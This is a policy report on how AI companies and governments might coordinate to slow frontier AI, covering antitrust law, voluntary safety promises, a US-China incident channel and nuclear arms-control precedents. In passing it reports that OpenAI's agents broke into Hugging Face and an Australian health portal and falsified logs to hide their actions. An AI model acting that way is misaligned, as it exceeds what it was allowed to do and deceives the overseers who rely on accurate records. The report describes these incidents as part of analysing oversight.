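Companies that wanted to cooperate would still need a lawful way to do it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever good they might do. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

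The penalties can be large because private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $5 a month each for a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion.

A court is unlikely to uphold an agreement that it considers a plain restriction of output, even if the motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would face a similar problem.

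| Joint act | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing model vulnerabilities, signs of attack and defences | Usually lawful | The information is technical and reveals little about prices or plans |
| Joint safety research and testing | Usually lawful | It can improve products, and each company still decides what to build |
| Common tests, with each company deciding what to do about the results | Probably lawful | Competition continues, unless the tests unfairly shut out smaller rivals |
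| Exchanging details of unreleased models or release dates | Doubtful | Rivals could use them to coordinate their plans |
| Agreeing that no model may be released until it passes a common test | Doubtful to risky | The agreement could delay products |
| Agreeing to slow down, pause or cap training compute | Risky | A court could treat it as a restriction of output |

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likens sharing incident reports and defensive techniques to the cybersecurity cooperation that regulators already accept, and treats talks about capabilities, release timing and the pace of innovation as legally riskier. These are general tendencies, since courts look closely at the details. A company may slow its own development, because the Sherman Act's ban on restrictive agreements doesn't apply to decisions it makes alone.

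The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint work partial protection under US antitrust law. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), the Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, and an agreed pause would probably count as one. Felstead proposes that Congress allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

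In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead argues that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but that assisting a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, so the two could then have an unlawful agreement.

Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter companies from cooperation that a court would have allowed. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly available models, and Felstead suggests fear of regulators may be one reason. Commercial secrecy would explain it just as well. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Felstead and Miller could both be right,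 because the law leaves companies much more room to share research than to agree to slow down.

US law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for a rule that would reduce competition. AI companies that can't agree to slow down without legal risk can therefore still ask Congress to require all of them to do so.

### What the enforcers have said

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay appeared. He said, as a personal opinion, that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

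Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open two days later. He said the government was considering whether to extend its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to AI, and that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that none had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

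Former officials also doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security. OpenAI's Lehane partly agreed, seeing no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Neither said the companies could lawfully agree to slow down together.

New guidance would give companies only limited protection. It would tell them what the agencies intend to prosecute, and it might persuade judges, but customers could still sue. Four subscribers to AI services did so on 18 September. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow development, largely through Amodei's essay and the public replies to it. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself. To win,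 they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough.

No waiver or updated antitrust guidance seems to have followed by early December. The Justice Department set up a task force in November to coordinate its cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). On 3 December it published guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' efforts to prevent crimes involving AI (Department of Justice, 2026), which is a separate question from what rival companies are allowed to agree on.

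### The record of voluntary promises

Companies have already made several promises that the law allows. The table covers those up to December 2026, including the pauses, evaluators and accord described below.

| Promise | Who made it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum information-sharing, 2025 | Member companies that joined | Apparently the members themselves | No published penalty |
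| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | No official inspector; outsiders can read the published policies | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism; Anthropic can also rewrite the policy |
| Pauses in 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Each company | None, since each decides when to resume |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | The evaluators | They can report problems but have no legal power to stop work |
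| White House accord | Six companies | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards | No direct legal penalty |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that supports safety research through a fund. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share safety information. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell whether a member has held back something important.

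The Seoul commitments, made at a summit in May 2024, were more demanding. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each promised to say what level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The signatories included both Chinese and American companies, which is rare for AI safety promises.

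The companies kept this promise unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, so about two in five signatories had none. Those that did publish chose their own limits and judged for themselves whether they had reached them. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the model's safety tests. Google denied it, and the commitments gave no one the power to settle the dispute.

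Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 is a harder test, because in it the company made a specific promise to pause its own development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

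That fits the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader whose rivals can see its progress can be cautious only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic could reasonably say that pausing alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. But if every developer followed the same rule, nobody would pause in a close race, when a pause would matter most. The change also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which made no exception for companies with strong competitors.

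### Pauses and a proposal to slow down together

Both companies stopped some work later that year after their own systems caused trouble. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Later that month, it paused training of its most capable models after more incidents with its agents. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

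These pauses show that a company can stop part of its work without an agreement, but not that it would stop for long while a rival advanced, or stop because of a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident. The companies paused to fix particular failures, so competitors had little reason to see the pauses as a lasting commitment to go slower. In the formal models, rivals slow down only if they see such a commitment.

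Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed a broader plan in three steps. In the first, each frontier company would bring in independent evaluators, such as METR, with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety rules and would report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. A company can take this step alone, so it raises few antitrust problems, and it could build some of the trust an agreement would need.

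In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain rate, its developer would have to meet specified safety requirements before going further. The companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wanted the government's help with antitrust law for this step. The third step would extend coordination to other governments, including undemocratic ones, with inspections to verify compliance.

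Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom US regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes his proposal sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers, while METR would be there only at the company's invitation. A company could presumably withdraw that invitation, although doing so would look bad and might warn its rivals that something was wrong.

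Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said the same day that they agreed. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

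None of the replies set a speed limit or a date, perhaps partly because publicly exchanging specific limits would have strengthened the plaintiffs' case. Omitting these details also let each company support the idea without finding out how much it would have to give up.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

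The accord gained some deadlines when officials met the signatories on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and that the companies "will aim" to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by the same date.

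These dates make the accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments, since outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor. The audits may reveal less, because each company hires its own auditor and writes its own standards, so two companies could both pass while accepting quite different risks. The measures announced so far also leave each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

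The accord might gain some legal weight indirectly. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the Justice Department cites the accord in its December guidance and tells companies to be ready to explain how they track risks, what they authorise their AI to do and how managers respond to incidents. Prosecutors may treat a company more leniently if its controls were serious, even if they failed. But the guidance creates no new legal obligations, and unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make the company criminally liable. Ignoring the accord would therefore be a problem mainly for a signatory already under criminal investigation.

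### A way out of the race, or a moat

One plausible reason for companies to ask for regulation is that they are stuck in a race they would like to leave together. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that this can happen to companies that care only about profit. A law would solve the antitrust problem and part of the trust problem, since it would bind every competitor and punish those that cheat. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018. Safeguards for that technology might cost a company more than it could earn back if its rivals didn't have to provide them.

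Large AI companies may also want rules that burden their smaller competitors. If a law required each company to spend $20 million on testing, the cost would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, but 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests would be writing the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Chinese state media suspected a plan to hold back China, and Amodei did write in his essay that he wanted to widen the American lead.

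Companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their statements. OpenAI's pauses delayed its work, and Anthropic's evaluators will see secrets it would rather keep. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing accident and had good commercial reasons to reassure customers, while Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause only seven months before it asked the whole industry to slow down. That sequence is consistent with a company wanting restraint but refusing to accept the disadvantages alone, and also with it wanting restraint on terms it helps to write.

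A proposed rule's content is a better guide to whom it would favour than its sponsor's motives. A rule that applied only above a high level of training compute would spare most small companies and fall mainly on the large ones asking for it. Licences for every developer, or technical standards that only the incumbents already met, would burden small companies more than large ones. Regulators could also address part of Ferguson's objection by attending the companies' talks, publishing what they agreed and letting smaller developers take part.

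Even then, safety and competition might conflict. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the race is slower when there are fewer companies. If so, a rule that kept newcomers out could make AI safer and the incumbents richer. The public would then depend on a few companies for the technology, and would need some way to make them keep their promises once they faced less competition.

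## Agreements between governments, chiefly the United States and China

A government could end the race among its companies by making all of them slow down, but it would then worry about developers abroad, so it would need an agreement with other governments. The agreements governments have reached on frontier AI since 2023 are political promises, with no courts to enforce them or inspectors to check compliance.

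### The summits and the safety institutes

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but left each country to choose its own policies.

Later summits added little to this. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out the thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, but China didn't sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration, but it was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its safety measures were voluntary.

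Britain and the United States also set up government institutes to test frontier models. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed an international network of these institutes, without China. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method changed the results. The exercise is useful groundwork because a treaty that required models to pass a test would need inspectors in different countries to reach the same score. But the institutes mostly test models that companies hand over voluntarily, and they can't stop a release.

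The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but China did not. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and sets no limit on how capable AI may become.

### Geneva and Lima

The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two delegations issued no joint statement. The next official dialogue came more than two years later, under a different American president.

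Biden and Xi were more specific in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both could accept this easily, since presumably neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to slow its AI development. The promise would still be hard to check, because an outsider can't easily tell how much a president's decision depends on what an AI system reports about an incoming attack.

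### One agreement in two texts

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Officials held the first round in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. During the visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for incidents.

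The two governments published separate texts that are nearly the same in substance. The White House wrote that the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the next exchange would take place by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same purpose and puts the next round in November. Neither government said what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the channel's value would depend on that definition and on "who sits at each end".

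The two governments' texts use different names for the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry kept "artificial intelligence" in its text. When asked, the ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". Mint noted that this neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account.

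The meaning of "superintelligence" could matter if anyone uses the channel. The agents that broke into websites in 2026 were not superintelligent in the sense researchers usually mean, so a government that didn't want to report an accident could claim that the agreement covered only more powerful systems. The White House evidently uses the word to mean AI in general, and one sentence saying so in a joint text would remove the doubt.

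The September round of the dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. This unusual arrangement gives AI a place in meetings that both governments already want to hold. It also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

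### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said that besides exchanging testing methods, the two countries needed to work on new areas of risk management as AI advanced. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, The Straits Times reported.

Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did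 not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The agreement on military AI that Bessent described went further than the Lima statement, covering all major military operations rather than just nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned human control only in general terms, without any limit on military systems. American officials haven't explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Under the second rule, a person could authorise an attack in the morning and leave software to choose the targets all day.

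The leaders did put other promises in writing. On the same day, they issued a declaration with President Putin reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists UN reform, energy supplies and international courts as other subjects of the declaration, but not AI.

The officials' next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that it took place or what it produced. The officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange they had promised for November. The two governments have not published an agreed definition of an incident, a list of contacts or shared testing methods.

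### What an incident channel needs

A government can't warn another about an accident it doesn't know about. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the company didn't work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report. If the agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing could have spent a week investigating an American attack before Washington knew about it.

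A duty to report has to come with a duty to monitor, because a developer can't report an incident if it doesn't notice what its system has done. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. A channel between national governments would also need someone to forward reports filed with US states to Washington.

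The threshold for giving notice determines what the channel can do. During the September talks, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Each government would presumably decide for itself which incidents qualified, and a government whose own system had caused an incident would have a reason to decide that it didn't. Unauthorised access, the trigger that one expert suggested to VOA, is easier to recognise but would produce many more reports. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health portal would have met that threshold, but perhaps not one that required serious physical or economic harm.

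Accidents and deliberate attacks also need different handling. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should be told quickly. A channel might therefore need officials with the authority to wake a president, since engineers alone may not be able to stop a retaliation. It might also need engineers who can compare technical evidence at any hour, because politicians may not understand what happened without them.

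The harder problem is to make a warning believable. Suppose 20 per cent of intrusions are deliberate. A government that calls to say "this was an accident" doesn't change those odds, because an attacker would say the same. Suppose also that an innocent government can produce convincing technical records 90 per cent of the time, while a guilty one can forge them 10 per cent of the time. If the caller supplies such records, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. If it supplies none, the chance rises to about 69 per cent.

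A government that withholds its records to protect a company's secrets may therefore look guilty even if it is innocent. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that whether the channel survives times of tension would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance on a short list of data to share, such as the times and addresses of an agent's connections, but not its code. Developers would also have to keep records that their own systems can't alter, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their actions.

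A government would also be more believable if it gave notice before the other detected anything, rather than explaining afterwards, because an attacker would not want to give up surprise.

### Brakes, human control and chips

After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he gave his reason, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

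Trump's promise of joint guardrails is consistent with all this if they cover accidents and don't limit the pace of development. He may instead have become more worried. He made the promise during a run of technology outages in the United States that ended with the replacement of the White House's cyber director. He has not described the guardrails, so both explanations remain possible.

Beijing talks more about control and international institutions. In 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and objected to technological monopolies and unilateral coercion. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September 2026 that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for global rules, alongside its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain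 exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

None of this is an offer to slow down, and neither government seems to have publicly offered the other a common limit on compute or capability. China's proposals would give it a larger part in writing the rules and weaken the case for export controls, as one might expect from a country that is behind in AI. Endorsing "human control" also commits a government to little until someone defines the phrase. A government could endorse it and still train the most powerful model it can, believing that its own engineers will control it.

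Chip controls make each government suspect the other's motives. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules addressed a gap that had let Chinese organisations rent abroad the computing power they couldn't buy. A few days earlier, the China Daily editorial *中美人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

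American officials see their country's lead in AI as a form of protection. Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington appears to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent and Cui describe nearly the same policy, one as a supporter and the other as a critic, and Beijing has little reason to accept permanent limits on those terms.

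The controls may also make a later agreement harder to check. Trump acknowledged that if the United States won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Inspectors would find it harder to count chips if China had its own industry than if a few companies supplied everyone. But the controls haven't stopped the talks. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite Chinese objections to the new rules, although it produced nothing that required much trust.

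### A ceiling or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to concede much. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If both are right, the American lead makes Washington more open to talks but also discourages it from accepting limits.

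Military talks give McGuire's view some support. American and Chinese officers held two days of meetings on crisis communication in early November and discussed unsafe encounters at sea later that month. But The Korea Times reported that progress on their memorandum on preventing accidents was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. AI incidents are much harder to define and observe than ships and aircraft.

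Sisson is more hopeful and told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. Work on an incident channel wouldn't be wasted, because a treaty on testing or compute would need much of the same groundwork. Former American officials also told Chow that talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a good reason for Washington to attend but also a reason for Beijing to say little.

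The promise widened from nuclear weapons in Lima to military decisions in general in Shenzhen. But the Shenzhen version is vaguer, and only American officials have described it, so it may not be progress of this kind. The long silence after Geneva is also a warning that a dialogue that depends on two leaders can lapse when one of them leaves office.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss a more demanding topic, what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose such duties on its own companies without seeing the other's models. This would test Sisson's view better than another summit, because developers would have to spend time meeting the duties and the two governments would have to write them down.

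### What other governments can add or block

The European Union can act without waiting for either rival. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they trained them, and requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents. American and Chinese companies can therefore come under the same rules even if their governments never agree on any. A company can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, and purely military systems are exempt.

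A few smaller countries have more direct influence on the AI race. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a limit on chip production would need Dutch cooperation. The Dutch foreign minister opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and insisted that export controls were his own country's decision, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. He and his Chinese counterpart also called for international rules on military AI. The Netherlands could help enforce a limit that both the United States and China wanted, or weaken one that Washington tried to impose alone.

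If the United States and China capped AI training on their own territory, a developer might rent chips in a third country, so inspectors would need access to data centres there too. The host countries would probably want something in return, such as cheap access to the models. Britain and Singapore could contribute testers who have already worked together, though Beijing might not accept close American partners as neutral inspectors.

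The UN can include every country, but it has little power over the two that matter most. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a 40-person scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. The Assembly can't make the United States follow the panel's advice. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The panel may be most useful for narrowing the disagreement over where the danger begins, a question neither rival is likely to let the other settle.

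Other countries also have their own reason to want to join the incident channel, because a line between the United States and China would not have warned the Australian government about the agent in its health portal.

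## What nuclear, biological, chemical and ozone agreements show

The United States and China have not agreed to any limits or inspections for AI, but rival governments have accepted both for other dangerous technologies. Some of those agreements worked well, but one did not stop a huge secret weapons programme, and another proposed agreement never got past negotiation.

### The Baruch Plan and the problem of who goes first

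In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a group including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written that March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the group didn't think inspections alone could prevent cheating. It wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

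Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen largely because Congress liked him, presented a harsher version to the UN on 14 June (Williams, 2005). His plan would have added swift punishment for violators and ended the Security Council veto on atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not have blocked its own punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his plan, countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

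Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Suppose a completed agreement was worth 10 to the Soviet Union, but it would lose secrets worth 4 in the survey, even if the Americans then walked away. It should accept only if it saw more than a 40 per cent chance that the Americans would complete the agreement. If the survey took place in four equal parts, with an American concession after each, the Soviet Union would lose only 1 if the Americans quit after the first part, and a 15 per cent chance would be enough. But smaller steps would have reduced the danger only partly, because a country that has scrapped three quarters of its bombs can still destroy cities with the rest.

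Inspection was no easier to agree on. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without Stalin seeing it as a threat to his country's survival. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Of the disputes over the Baruch Plan, the one about the Security Council veto got the most attention and probably mattered least. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, however the Council voted. *Cold War to Code War*, a paper by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, takes the plan's failure as evidence that governments resist giving up sovereignty, and recommends making it politically easier for them to do so. That might have helped with the veto, but the United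 States and the Soviet Union would still have disagreed about inspection and the order in which each side had to act.

Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved it. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, still compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

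### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the 1960s the superpowers found that they both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. The other members gave up the right to build any. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament in good faith, though the treaty set no deadline.

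The Soviet Union would not agree to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States was planning a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would serve, so Washington dropped the plan. West Germany and Italy worried that inspectors would steal commercial secrets and that an unequal treaty would bind them forever. The United States and Britain offered to accept inspections of their own civilian plants, and the negotiators limited the treaty to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. The time limit fits Fearon's theory that governments hold out less over the terms of a temporary deal. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

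The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the inspections, or safeguards, which work much like a financial audit. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90, it should have 510. If inspectors find only 502, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. A measuring error of 1 per cent would be about 5 kilograms, so a large plant needs very accurate measurements.

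An audit can't find a plant that nobody has declared. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency can't punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted tighter limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually abandoned them, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

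Even so, far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. The treaty doesn't fully explain why so few countries have the bomb, because many that could have built one relied on American or Soviet protection instead.

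### SALT and START

The superpowers also limited their own weapons, starting with the ones that satellites could see. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers, meaning missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries were learning to put several on one missile. A country could replace a single-warhead missile with one carrying ten without adding a launcher. Both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

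The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 closed that gap. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association. Since nobody could count a missile's warheads from space, the treaty assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, based partly on its flight tests. Each of the largest Soviet missiles counted as ten warheads, so the 154 that the treaty allowed used up 1,540 of the 6,000.

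Missiles on trucks and trains were harder to count because a country could move and hide them. In 1989 President Bush's national security adviser, Scowcroft, advised against changing the American position on mobile missiles until the government had dealt with its worries about verification (*Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Negotiators responded by having inspectors watch the factories. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank critical of the later New START treaty, describes permanent monitoring at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, where inspectors stayed at the gates around the clock and checked every vehicle and container big enough to hold a missile. They could count the missiles that came out without learning how the factory worked inside.

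START combined this with several other checks:

- Each country told the other how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where they were.
- Inspectors visited bases, sometimes at short notice, and watched the destruction of missiles and launchers.
- Each country shared the data its missiles transmitted during test flights and agreed not to encrypt them.
- Both used satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's.

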